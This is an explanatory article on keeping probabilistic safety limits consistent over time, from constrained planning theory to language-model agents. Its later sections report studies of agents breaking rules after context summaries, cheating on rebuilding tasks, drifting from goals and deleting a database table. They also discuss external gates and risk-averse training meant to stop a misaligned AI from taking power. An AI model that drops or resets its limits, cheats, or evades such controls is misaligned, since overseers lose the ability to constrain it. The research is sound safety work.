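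The ban on randomising exaggerates the effect in this example. With the satisfaction values that Chow and Pavone use, squandering after a win gives about 21 units of satisfaction per unit of risk, while spending freely after a loss gives 50. So if ε is 0.1, an agent that can randomise saves after a win and, after a loss, spends freely with probability 0.64. Its expected satisfaction is 17.75, compared with 14 for the best plan without randomising. But if squandering after a win gave 100 units of satisfaction instead of 50, it would give about 74 per unit of risk, and the agent would go back to squandering after a win.

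A branch with probability ε can add at most ε to the total risk, whatever the rewards are. If blizzards occur on 1% of the courier's days, a plan in which it always crashes in a blizzard uses only 0.01 of its 0.10 limit. Binding the courier to that plan, or giving it a risk allowance of 1 for blizzards, would make it carry out the plan and crash in every blizzard.

### Which outcomes should still count

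Haviv thought that an agent at state y should ignore Chain 1, which it can no longer enter. In 2009 Alexander Shapiro, who works on optimisation under uncertainty, defined time consistency similarly, as the requirement that an optimal decision should not depend on scenarios that the decision-maker already knows can't happen. By that standard, adjusting the limit at y for the harm in Chain 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the agent's choice still depends on Chain 1.

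Chong and colleagues reply that a limit should cover only what the agent's decisions can affect. In Haviv's example, they would limit the share of bad steps in Chains 2 and 3 and set no limit for Chain 1. This goes further than Shapiro's definition because it leaves out Chain 1 from the beginning, when the agent still has a probability of one half of going there but can't influence whether it does. Nothing drops out of the calculation later, and action b is best from both x and y. The agent's expected reward from x rises from 5 to 10, and its expected share of bad steps rises from 0.125 to 0.15, which breaks the limit if 0.125 was meant to cover all runs that start at x.

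The rule is harder to apply when the agent has some influence over the harm. Suppose a profitable shortcut at x raises the probability of entering Chain 1 from 0.5 to 0.9. If only Chains 2 and 3 have limits, nothing discourages the agent from taking the shortcut. Chong and colleagues object to a single limit at x even when the agent can influence its entry into Chain 1, because that limit misrepresents the effect of the choice at y. The designer would need one limit at x on the probability of entering Chain 1 and another at y on the harm that follows.

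### Plans that give up

A plan can also be objectionable because of how it uses its permitted failures. Schmid and colleagues simulated a delivery robot that has to succeed with probability 0.6, and in some runs it gives up because failing takes little effort. When they varied the required probability, successful runs took the same effort, and a lower requirement only made the robot stay where it was in more runs.

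Their alternative gives each run h a weight a(h) between 0 and 1. If C(h) is the cost of the run and α the required probability of success, the agent solves

$$\min_{\pi,\,a}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[a(h)\,C(h)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[a(h)\,\mathbf 1\{h\text{ is safe}\}\right]\ge\alpha.$$

Failed runs get a weight of 0, so the agent gains nothing by failing at a low cost. If every successful run had a weight of 1, the agent could lower its average cost by deliberately crashing whenever a run's cost became high. The solution therefore also gives a weight of 0 to successful runs above a certain cost. These runs don't count toward the average cost or the required success, so the agent gains nothing by crashing them.

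In the delivery test, the new objective reduced the average cost of successful runs by about 10%. Schmid and colleagues also compared the two objectives in four other simulated areas, again with a required success probability of 0.6:

| Area | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, new | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, new | Successful runs, new, learned by trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
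| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 | 15.30 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.30 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 14.45 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.31 |

Failed runs have a higher cost under the new objective because the robot now fails while trying to reach the target. With dynamic programming, the cost of successful runs falls by 1% to 24%. This saving disappears in three of the four areas when the robot learns its policy by reinforcement learning, so the new objective doesn't guarantee better deliveries if the training method can't find a good policy.

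Runs with a weight of 0 don't affect the result, so policies with different levels of safety can tie for best. Schmid and colleagues suggest a second optimisation that picks the safest of them.

The new objective removes the reward for giving up, but it still measures success from the start of the task, so it doesn't make the robot keep its plan. The standard constraint has the same weakness. Suppose a robot tosses a weighted coin, gives up with probability 0.4, and otherwise takes a route that always succeeds. After the toss, its plan has a success probability of either 0 or 1. If the robot then plans again with the required success probability reset to 0.6, it tosses the coin again, whatever the first result was.

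### Limits on every path

In "squander or save", a limit that must hold on every path rules out squandering after a win. It also rules out free spending after a loss, because that has a bankruptcy share of 0.4. The person therefore saves in both cases, and with ε at 0.1, expected satisfaction falls from 14 to 12.

The greater difficulty is finding any policy that complies. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, write that an autonomous car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". Piunovskiy notes that problems with almost-sure limits often have no feasible policy.

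The main exception is when the agent knows before it acts how much of a resource the action will use. In Piunovskiy's example, a server handles one customer at a time and turns away anyone who arrives while it is busy. Fast service costs extra, and the total extra cost must never exceed a budget. The server can always meet this limit by using slow service. When the budget doesn't shrink or grow with time, the best policy is to use fast service whenever a customer is present and the remaining budget covers it. The server can follow this policy without forecasting how many customers will come.

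A designer can also turn a limit on an average into one that holds on every path, by letting the allowance itself depend on chance. Carpentier and colleagues add a record Z that starts at the original limit. At each step, the agent plans how Z will change after each possible event, and these changes must average zero. If g is the harm at the end of the task, the new limit is

$$g(X_T)\le Z_T\ \text{ on every path},\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[Z_{t+1}\mid\text{events up to }t\right]=Z_t.$$

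For the courier, g is 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise. Z starts at 0.10 and can move to 0.08 in a storm and 0.12 in clear weather. It must end at 1 or more whenever the courier crashes. Since the average of Z stays at 0.10, the probability of a crash can't exceed 0.10. As with the remaining risk allowance, the agent keeps its plan as long as it keeps track of Z. But the people near a particular trip are no safer than before, because the plan can still move Z to 1 in any blizzard.

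### Limits on every step

By the union bound (Boole's inequality), a designer can replace a limit of 0.10 on a 100-step mission with a limit of 0.001 on each step.

The stepwise limit can be much stricter than the original limit if failures cluster. If the steps are independent, a risk of 0.001 at each step over 100 steps gives a mission risk of 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.095, close to the full 0.10. If a drone that leaves its corridor always stays outside for ten steps, the same stepwise limit keeps the mission risk to about 0.01. The agent then gives up reward to be safer than the operator asked.

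Dividing the limit equally can reduce the reward much more. With a limit of 0.05 for each curve, the racing car can't take either one fast, because doing so carries a risk of 0.10, so it earns 0 instead of 5. The courier can't cross the icy bridge, because the risk of 0.08 is more than its share for that step.

Unequal shares solve both problems. The designer can give the car 0.10 for the first curve and 0 for the second, or give the courier 0.08 for the bridge and 0.02 for the hill. If the shares are fixed in advance, re-solving doesn't restore risk the agent has already taken. But a fixed schedule must give each step the same share on every branch. The weather courier takes all its risk in a single step, and if the same 0.10 applies in storms and clear weather, it goes fast in the storm and slow in clear weather, as it does when it re-solves naively.

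### The same limit in every state

A designer can require the risk from the current point onward to stay below the same number in every state, instead of giving each step a share. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study this limit for systems such as autonomous cars. In every state, they want the agent to take the best-performing safe action, or the least unsafe action if none is safe. They also don't allow the agent to choose at random, so that people can explain its choices.

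An ordinary learning algorithm may never settle on such a policy. In the paper's example, four positions lie in a row: failure, state 1, state 2 and the goal. In state 1, the agent chooses left or right and moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. In state 2, it has no choice and reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to state 1. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so the agent prefers to go left, because failing is the quickest way to end the task. The probability of failure must not exceed 0.85.

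| Choice in state 1 now | Choice on later visits | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | 0.82 |
| Left | Left | 0.89 |
| Right | Left | 0.73 |
| Right | Right | 0.59 |

If the current policy is to go right, going left once has a failure probability of 0.82, which is within the limit. The algorithm therefore changes the policy to left. But always going left has a failure probability of 0.89, so the algorithm changes the policy back to right, and this continues forever.

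The cause is the same one that makes a naive agent misjudge its risk. Each choice looks safe only if later choices differ from it. No deterministic policy is stable here, but a randomised policy that goes left on about 82% of visits would be stable, with a failure probability of exactly 0.85.

Lee and colleagues stop the switching by making exclusions permanent. An action stays available only if it has passed every earlier check, so once left has failed, the agent always goes right. Early estimates in learning are often wrong, though, and a permanent exclusion based on one of them could do lasting damage. Their full method therefore starts with the probability of failing within one step, which doesn't depend on later choices, then checks two steps, three steps, and so on up to a horizon N:

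$$\max_{n\le N}\hat P^{\,n}(s,a)\le\theta.$$

Here θ is the limit and P̂<sup>n</sup>(s, a) is the estimated probability of failing within n steps after action a. In the example, the left action passes the checks for one to four steps, where the estimate is at most 0.847, but fails the check for five steps, where the estimate is 0.878. With a horizon of four steps, the method would have missed the problem.

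The list of available actions can only get shorter, so eventually it stops changing. From then on, the agent faces an ordinary decision problem with fewer actions and no separate limit, and its plan is time consistent if it keeps using the same list. For the racing car, the two-step check rules out going fast on the first curve, because the car would also go fast on the second. The car then takes the first curve slowly and the second fast, and earns 3. The sophisticated car chooses the same plan.

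In a small grid world with a cliff, Lee and colleagues compared this method with ordinary value iteration across the full range of limits. Over a wide range around 0.8, the ordinary algorithm kept switching between policies and wrongly estimated that its policy was safe. The new method had neither problem. Lee and colleagues don't report how much reward the new method gave up, but in the four-position example it accepts a failure probability of 0.59 when the limit is 0.85.

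### Nested risk measures

A limit on the probability of a collision treats a scratched bumper the same as a fatal crash. Majumdar and Pavone recommend that robots use measures such as conditional value at risk, which is the average loss across the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. They note that international banking regulators adopted this measure for market risk in 2014, replacing one that ignores how large the worst losses are.

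Such a measure can lead to contradictory judgments over time when it is applied once to the total cost. Chow and Pavone describe a problem that is judged unacceptable at the start but acceptable in every state that follows. The figures below show the same contradiction. Costs are relative to a budget, so a negative number means under budget, and the average over the worst two thirds of outcomes must not exceed zero. States A and B are equally likely.

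| Viewed from | Equally likely costs | Average of the worst two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 20, −22, −22 | −1 |
| State B | −2, −2, −2 | −2 |
| The start | 20, −2, −2, −2, −22, −22 | 3.5 |

In state A, the worst two thirds include one of the −22 outcomes, which offsets the 20. At the start, both −22 outcomes are in the best third, so the calculation leaves them out. An agent that applied this limit only in states A and B would therefore break it at the start. This can't happen with a limit on expected harm or on the probability of harm.

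A nested measure avoids the contradiction by measuring risk one step at a time, starting from the end. If Z<sub>t</sub> is the cost at step t and ρ<sub>t</sub> is the measure applied there, the total risk is

$$Z_0+\rho_0\Big(Z_1+\rho_1\big(Z_2+\dots+\rho_{T-1}(Z_T)\big)\Big).$$

In the example, the inner step gives −1 for state A and −2 for state B. The average over the worst two thirds of these is −1.25, so the problem is acceptable at the start too. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) cites a theorem that, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent risk measure has this nested form.

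The result can be hard to interpret. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of entering a dangerous area, where it has a 10% chance of causing harm. The total probability of harm is 0.01. If harm counts as 1, the average over the worst 10% of outcomes is 0.1. The nested version takes this average twice. Within the dangerous area, the worst 10% of outcomes are all harmful, so the risk there is 1. The worst 10% of cases overall are those in which the agent enters that area, so the overall risk is also 1, the same as if harm were certain.

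Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, report that managers felt such measures could be "overly conservative". They also show that nesting a measure can raise or lower the measured risk compared with applying it once, as the two examples here do. A designer who wants a nested limit to guarantee the original one therefore needs a nested measure that is never lower than the original. Iancu and colleagues identify the closest such measure but show that calculating its distance from the original is intractable in general.

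### Why a consistent measure is not enough

Time consistency concerns how a risk measure ranks plans. If one plan is less risky than another in every later state, and both cause the same harm until then, the measure must also rank it as less risky now. Expected harm meets this condition, but the courier still abandons its plan under a limit on expected harm.

A limit sets a maximum for a plan's risk, and a consistent ranking doesn't determine what that maximum should be later. After the courier sees the weather, the measure still ranks going slow as less risky than going fast. But whether going fast is acceptable depends on whether the limit is now 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12. This is why Chow and Pavone leave the later limits open when they define the problem.

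If the agent minimises a nested measure and has no separate limit, it can usually find a consistent plan by dynamic programming. Even then, other optimal plans may be inconsistent. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) gives an example with a worst-case measure in which two plans both have a risk of 4. One of them has a cost of 2 in a branch where 1 was possible, but this doesn't raise its risk because the worst case lies in another branch. An agent following that plan will change it if it reaches the first branch and re-solves. Nested measures of the worst outcomes can have the same problem. It can't arise with a strictly monotone measure, because reducing the cost in any branch reduces the risk.

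A moving horizon can also make decisions inconsistent over time. Under the Basel II rules, banks calculate market risk over the next ten days, and credit and operational risk over the next year, so the end point of each calculation moves later every day. Cohen and Elliott (2018), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, show that decisions made this way are inconsistent in general, even if the underlying measure is consistent. The same problem applies to a robot that always plans ten steps ahead.

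Nested limits also take a lot of computation. *Risk-averse risk-constrained optimal control* (2019) represents the future as a tree of possible events and finds that the number of variables and constraints grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Even with only two possible events per step, a tree for 20 steps has about two million nodes. Nested limits need more constraints than separate limits for each stage, though the order of magnitude is the same.

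### Guarantee, feasibility and reward

A designer can also keep the overall limit, let the agent carry its remaining risk allowance, and cap that allowance in every state. The agent then can't save up risk for an unlikely branch, and it doesn't get a fresh allowance when it re-solves. The table compares this with the other limits, using 0.10 for every limit. The nested measure averages over the worst half of outcomes at each step, and none of the agents randomises.

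| Limit | What it guarantees | When no plan complies | Racing car's reward | Weather courier's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall limit, with the allowance carried | Total risk at most 0.10 from the start | The safest plan exceeds 0.10 | 5 | 7 |
| The same, with the allowance capped at 0.10 | Also at most 0.10 from every later point | A state the agent can't avoid has a higher minimum risk | 5 | 5 |
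| Fresh limit in every state, counting later choices | Also at most 0.10 from every later point | As above, or later choices leave too little room for an unavoidable early risk | 3 | 5 |
| Equal share for each risky step | Total at most 0.10, and each step within its share | An unavoidable step exceeds its share | 0 | 5 |
| No crash on any path | No crashes | The agent can't rule out a crash | 0 | No plan |
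| Nested measure | Total at most 0.10, usually much less | The safest plan's compounded risk exceeds 0.10 | 0 | 4 |

At every point, the capped allowance gives the racing car the same protection as a fresh limit, and the car earns 5 instead of 3. For the weather courier, a cap of 0.10 lowers the reward by 2 units because it rules out going fast in clear weather. Raising the cap to 0.12 restores the original plan and its reward of 7, and still rules out a plan that always crashes in blizzards. If even the slow speed has a crash risk above 0.12 in a blizzard, the courier needs the option of staying at home.

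## What is known about language-model agents working under limits

The agents described so far calculate their plans or learn them by trial and error. In a language-model agent, a program instead gives a language model a text, called its context, that holds the instructions and a record of events so far, and the model writes the next action. The program carries out the action, for example by running a database command. It then adds the result to the context and runs the model again, so in a loose sense the agent re-solves its problem at every step.

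No study appears to have tested whether an agent with probabilistic safety limits abandons its plans for the same reason as the courier. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers related questions, mostly with models that have since been replaced by newer ones.

### What a test would have to show

The same model, with the same goal and the same facts, would have to state a plan at the start and later depart from it because it applied the limit again. The weather courier would make a good test. A researcher could give a model the table of speeds, risks and rewards, explain that the 0.10 limit is an average over all weather, and ask for a plan. The researcher would then reveal the weather and ask for a speed. Over many runs, the pattern of choices would point to a cause:

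| In a storm | In clear weather | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Fast | The model kept its plan |
| Fast | Slow | It applied the 0.10 limit afresh |
| Fast | Fast | It forgot or ignored the limit |
| Slow | Slow | It became more cautious |

A model that misread 0.10 as a limit on each trip would reveal the mistake in its initial plan, which would be to go fast in a storm and slow in clear weather. Sensible updating couldn't explain a later change either, since the table gave the weather and its probability in advance. To confirm that re-applying the limit causes the departures from the plan, the researcher could replace the limit with a penalty of 50 per unit of crash risk. The best plan would stay the same, but the model would have no limit to re-apply, so the departures should disappear.

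Models also vary from run to run, so the test needs a baseline for that variation. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) gave each model each task 30 times. In most cases, similar estimates of the risk led to the same decision or a neighbouring one, but Grok 4 varied noticeably more in two of the tasks. Short-sightedness could also make an agent's later choice differ from its plan. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for agents that look only one step ahead on some decisions, discount distant consequences or tend to repeat their last action.

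A written plan may also differ from what the model was going to do. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted models at many points in their reasoning and measured which action they would choose if forced to answer. Over 1,276 decisions, the preferred action changed 6.0 times on average before it settled. In 753 of these decisions, the reasoning also named a choice, and the preference almost always settled first, typically 523 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. These changes happen while the model is deciding on a single action, so they aren't abandoned plans, but they are a reason to ask for the model's choice in each kind of weather several times before revealing the actual weather.

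### Plans that change with new information or dwindling resources

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of how models keep plans. Its agents searched for a coin among nine rooms without knowing how the rooms were connected. "Aggressive" agents guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin and replanned when a move failed. "Conservative" agents planned only over connections they had seen. Across 100 floor plans and three models, both found the coin about equally often, but the conservative agents made far fewer failed moves. When the aggressive agents were given accurate statistics about the layouts, they needed about 40% fewer calls to the model than the conservative ones.

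These agents replan because a move fails, so they are responding to new information. The experiment also sets no limit on harm and defines safety as making few failed moves.

Some of the aggressive agents wrote a formal description of the rooms for a separate planning program and treated likely connections almost as facts. One can infer that an agent that treats the most likely branch as certain would apply a probabilistic limit on average risk to that branch alone, because it has no other branches to average over.

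Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that have to stop when their resources run out. They prove that a reward-maximising agent of this kind becomes reckless when it has few resources and little time, because it can't lose more than it has left. With few resources and a long time ahead, it becomes cautious, because it would miss many future rewards if it ran out.

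Five language models were tested on a simple game. The player starts with $1 and picks a coin in each round. The silver coin always pays $1, while the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends when the money runs out. Over three rounds, starting with gold gives an expected final amount of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. The three reasoning models chose gold when they had time to think and silver when told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver. In a ten-round game, where silver is the better choice, all five chose it.

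Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe the test as qualitative. It records only the first choice, so it couldn't reveal an abandoned plan. A change in attitude to risk can also be part of the plan. In the three-round game, the best plan is to choose gold, choose gold again after a win, and then choose silver with $21 or gold with $1. A player who switches to silver at $21 is still following the plan, because the money left is part of the state.

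The transcripts also show why a test has to check how the model interprets its instructions. In the three-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated that a player with less than $10 could lose only what they had, but in the last round of the ten-round game, it counted the full $10 loss.

### Keeping to a budget

Several studies give agents a budget of money, tool calls or tokens. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini exceeded its budget in 32.8% of tasks even with explicit information about its costs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict at each step how much more they would need to spend. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were likely to fail. Stronger agents predicted only somewhat better, with a correlation of about 0.35.

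Training can help agents keep to a budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that untrained Qwen3.5 models kept to budgets poorly, even with the same budget information as the trained versions. After training with feedback on the total and remaining budget, they completed more tasks within budget. A designer can also make the whole system fit the budget before it starts. The multi-agent systems in *BAMAS* (2025) overspent on none of 1,319 grade-school maths problems and on at most 3% of tasks in any test. The tasks in the two papers differ too much to show which approach works better.

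As with the infusion pump's daily maximum, an agent can work out what is left of any of these budgets by subtracting what it has used. An agent that exceeds its budget has therefore counted or forecast badly, but a model could do both perfectly and still reset a probability limit. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tests whether seven agents change their choice of tools when the stated budget changes. Replacing its prices with probabilities of harm would bring the test closer to the courier's problem.

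### Forgetting the limit and resetting it

When the context gets too long, the program usually asks the model to summarise it and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, can delete the agent's rules. In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, some unrelated work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was in the context, but after one summary they broke it 30% of the time. For a rule against purchases above $100, the violation rate rose by 43 percentage points. For five of the models, an independent model checked whether the summaries had kept the rule. Those five never broke the rule when the summary kept it, and broke it 38% of the time when the summary left it out.

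*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of summarising from the effect of deleting constraints more directly. Agents never crossed their boundaries when they had the full context or a summary that kept the constraints, but they crossed them 87% of the time when the summary left the constraints out.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied longer tasks, in which agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The first summary of an agent's work so far left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93, although the summarising prompt asked for constraints to be kept. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries left out 6.2% of the instructions about what to build and 36.8% of those about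 what to leave alone. The missing rules don't explain why agents started cheating in the rebuilding tasks, because the cheating began before the first summary.

An agent can also drift from its goal while its instructions are still in the context. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured this over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents it tested tended to drift more under adversarial pressure and when the task required them to adapt over a long time. The report links the drift partly to agents copying patterns from earlier in the context.

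None of these tests would detect an agent that remembers its limit but forgets how much risk it has already taken. Suppose the program summarises the courier's context after the icy bridge. The summary keeps the instruction to hold the crash risk of the trip at or below 0.10 but omits the 0.08 that the courier has already risked. The constraint would count as preserved in these studies, but a courier that applies it to the hill alone could accept a further risk of 0.10 there, which would bring the total risk to 0.172.

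Shiyang Chen's remedy, which reinserts the original rules after every summary, reduced violations to 0% using about 47 tokens. It suits a fixed rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders. With a probability limit, it would give the agent the original 0.10 each time, but after the bridge the agent needs the remaining allowance of 0.0217.

### Where the allowance could be stored

A risk allowance is easiest to keep in the agent's context, but it can be lost when the context is summarized. Shiyang Chen found no increase in violations when a rule was in the system message, a block of instructions that many programs preserve. If the allowance were kept there, the program would have to update it as the agent takes risks. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) uses a similar method for tool calls and tokens, separately recording how many remain after each step. To track a probability of harm, the program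 would also need the agent's plan for the other branches and an estimate of each action's risk.

An agent's allowance could also be stored in a file. Salle and colleagues argue that agents recover well from compaction because they can reread their own files, so an allowance stored this way would probably survive compaction too. After a restart, the file helps only if the new session reads it.

Handing work to another agent can also pass on goal drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models managing a simulated hedge fund kept to their goal well under pressure, but often drifted when given the context of a weaker agent that had drifted. An agent that receives a full transcript along with the remaining allowance could therefore pick up the previous agent's bad habits. It may be safer to hand over only the instructions, the remaining allowance and the plan it belongs to, though nobody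 has tested this for risk limits.

Copying the limit to each agent is even worse when agents work in parallel. If one agent splits a job among ten others whose risks are independent and gives each a limit of 0.10, the probability that at least one causes harm can reach 0.65. The agents need to share one limit on their combined risk.

### Pricing each side effect

A proposal from May 2026 keeps such an allowance outside the model. Hao-Hsuan Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats each action with outside consequences, such as a payment or a deleted table, like a small insurance policy. The contract names a safe default for each action in advance. For sending an email, this might be saving a draft. The price of action a is the extra risk compared with its safe default a<sup>0</sup>:

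$$c_t(a)=\rho_t\left(L^{a}\right)-\rho_t\left(L^{a^0}\right).$$

Here L is the final loss if the agent takes the action and then follows a fixed policy, and ρ<sub>t</sub> is a nested risk measure. The exact amount of the budget an action uses is hard to compute, so a gate uses a cautious upper estimate. If the estimate fits within the remaining budget, the gate allows the action and subtracts the estimate from the budget. Otherwise, it blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or refers the decision to a human.

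The paper proves four results:

1. The price is well defined and consistent over time once the contract fixes the safe defaults, the later policy, the risk measure and the models of the world. Other ways of dividing up the risk are possible.
2. Splitting an action into smaller ones doesn't change the total price within one "underwriting boundary", which might cover one company's refunds over a set period.
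3. An irreversible action that can cause extra loss has a positive price, under stated conditions. It raises the capital needed for the whole set of permitted actions only if it is riskier than everything already permitted.
4. If all the estimates are high enough with probability 1 − δ, the true prices of the permitted actions add up to no more than the starting budget with at least that probability.

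The second result depends on calculating budget use from the running total. In one test, a total of E dollars in refunds uses 1.5 × (E − 50) units of budget, and the first $50 uses none. A $500 refund uses 675 units, as do ten $50 coupons. With a budget of 500, the gate blocks the refund but would let through the first seven coupons, worth $350, if it checked them one at a time against the running total. The final version of the contract therefore calculates the budget use of the whole bundle before it releases any of it.

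Hao-Hsuan Chen's *Insuring Every Action* (2026) reports tests in four settings, including recorded customer-service conversations and a live database. In the live test, three models worked on two clean-up tasks over 150 runs. With a budget of 500, the gate prevented the loss in all 30 runs that used its standard safe defaults. Deleting the table in one task was priced at about 6,359, well above the budget, so the result shows that the gate works as programmed but not that its prices are right. With a budget of 6,500, the two OpenAI models deleted the table in all five runs and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two. After a first refusal at the low budget, the models proposed an average of between 1.0 and 2.4 more priced actions.

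Neither paper tests whether agents keep their plans, but the courier example shows what to expect. Suppose a crash counts as a loss of 1, ρ is a plain average, the safe default is to stay put, and the later policy takes no further risk. Crossing the bridge carries a risk of 0.08, which leaves 0.02 for the hill regardless of what the courier remembers, and the total risk stays below 0.10. In the weather example, going fast carries a risk of 0.09 in a storm, which the gate allows, and 0.12 in clear weather, which it blocks. The courier earns 5 instead of 7, as it does when it re-solves with a fresh limit.

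The choice of safe default matters too. If the default were to go slow, the risks the gate counts would fall to 0.05 and 0.10, and it would allow both. The crash risk would then be 0.105, because the gate counts only the risk beyond the default.

Hao-Hsuan Chen doesn't claim that the gate makes an agent's behavior safer overall, since there may be no safer way to do the task. The proof assumes that new sessions and substitute agents can't reset the record, and Chen warns that simple designs don't meet this condition. If each session has its own boundary, restarting gives the agent a new budget.

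### Reasoning out of risk aversion

A gate limits an agent from outside, while a designer might prefer an agent that dislikes risk itself. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. A misaligned AI of this kind might accept a small, reliable payment rather than gamble on a rebellion. Forethought's main example uses the utility function

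$$u(w)=1-e^{-0.01w},$$

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Such an AI would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of owning the universe. Forethought considers the worry that a sophisticated AI would find this preference irrational and reason its way out of it.

Its first reply is that the preference is coherent. The AI maximises the expected value of a fixed function, so if its probabilities are also coherent, nobody can exploit it through a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that leave it worse off overall.

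Forethought also rejects the argument that an agent should abandon risk aversion because good gambles become attractive when repeated many times. Under the utility function Forethought chose, repeating a rejected gamble doesn't make it acceptable. The AI rejects a gamble X if the average of e<sup>−0.01X</sup> is above 1, and for independent gambles these averages multiply. For an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, the average is about 1.43, so the AI rejects one such gamble and also rejects 100 of them, although their expected gain is $5,000. The same holds if 100 copies of the AI face one gamble each.

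A real AI could only approximate this function, so it might still be exploitable. Forethought answers that limited computing power would be the cause of any such weakness, so changing the AI's preferences wouldn't help.

These replies are theoretical, and they concern an AI that already has the intended preferences. If the AI reasoned its way out of them, its goals would have changed, whereas the courier abandons its plan without changing its goals. An AI that maximises this function without a separate limit has no reason to abandon its plans as the courier does. Its attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on its current wealth, which suggests that a restart that erased its record of past earnings wouldn't change its choices. If an operator added a limit on the probability of harm, the courier's problem would return.

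Whether training can produce such preferences is still an open question. Forethought suggests training on gambles with prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, but it acknowledges that the step from these gambles to a real opportunity to take power would be far larger.
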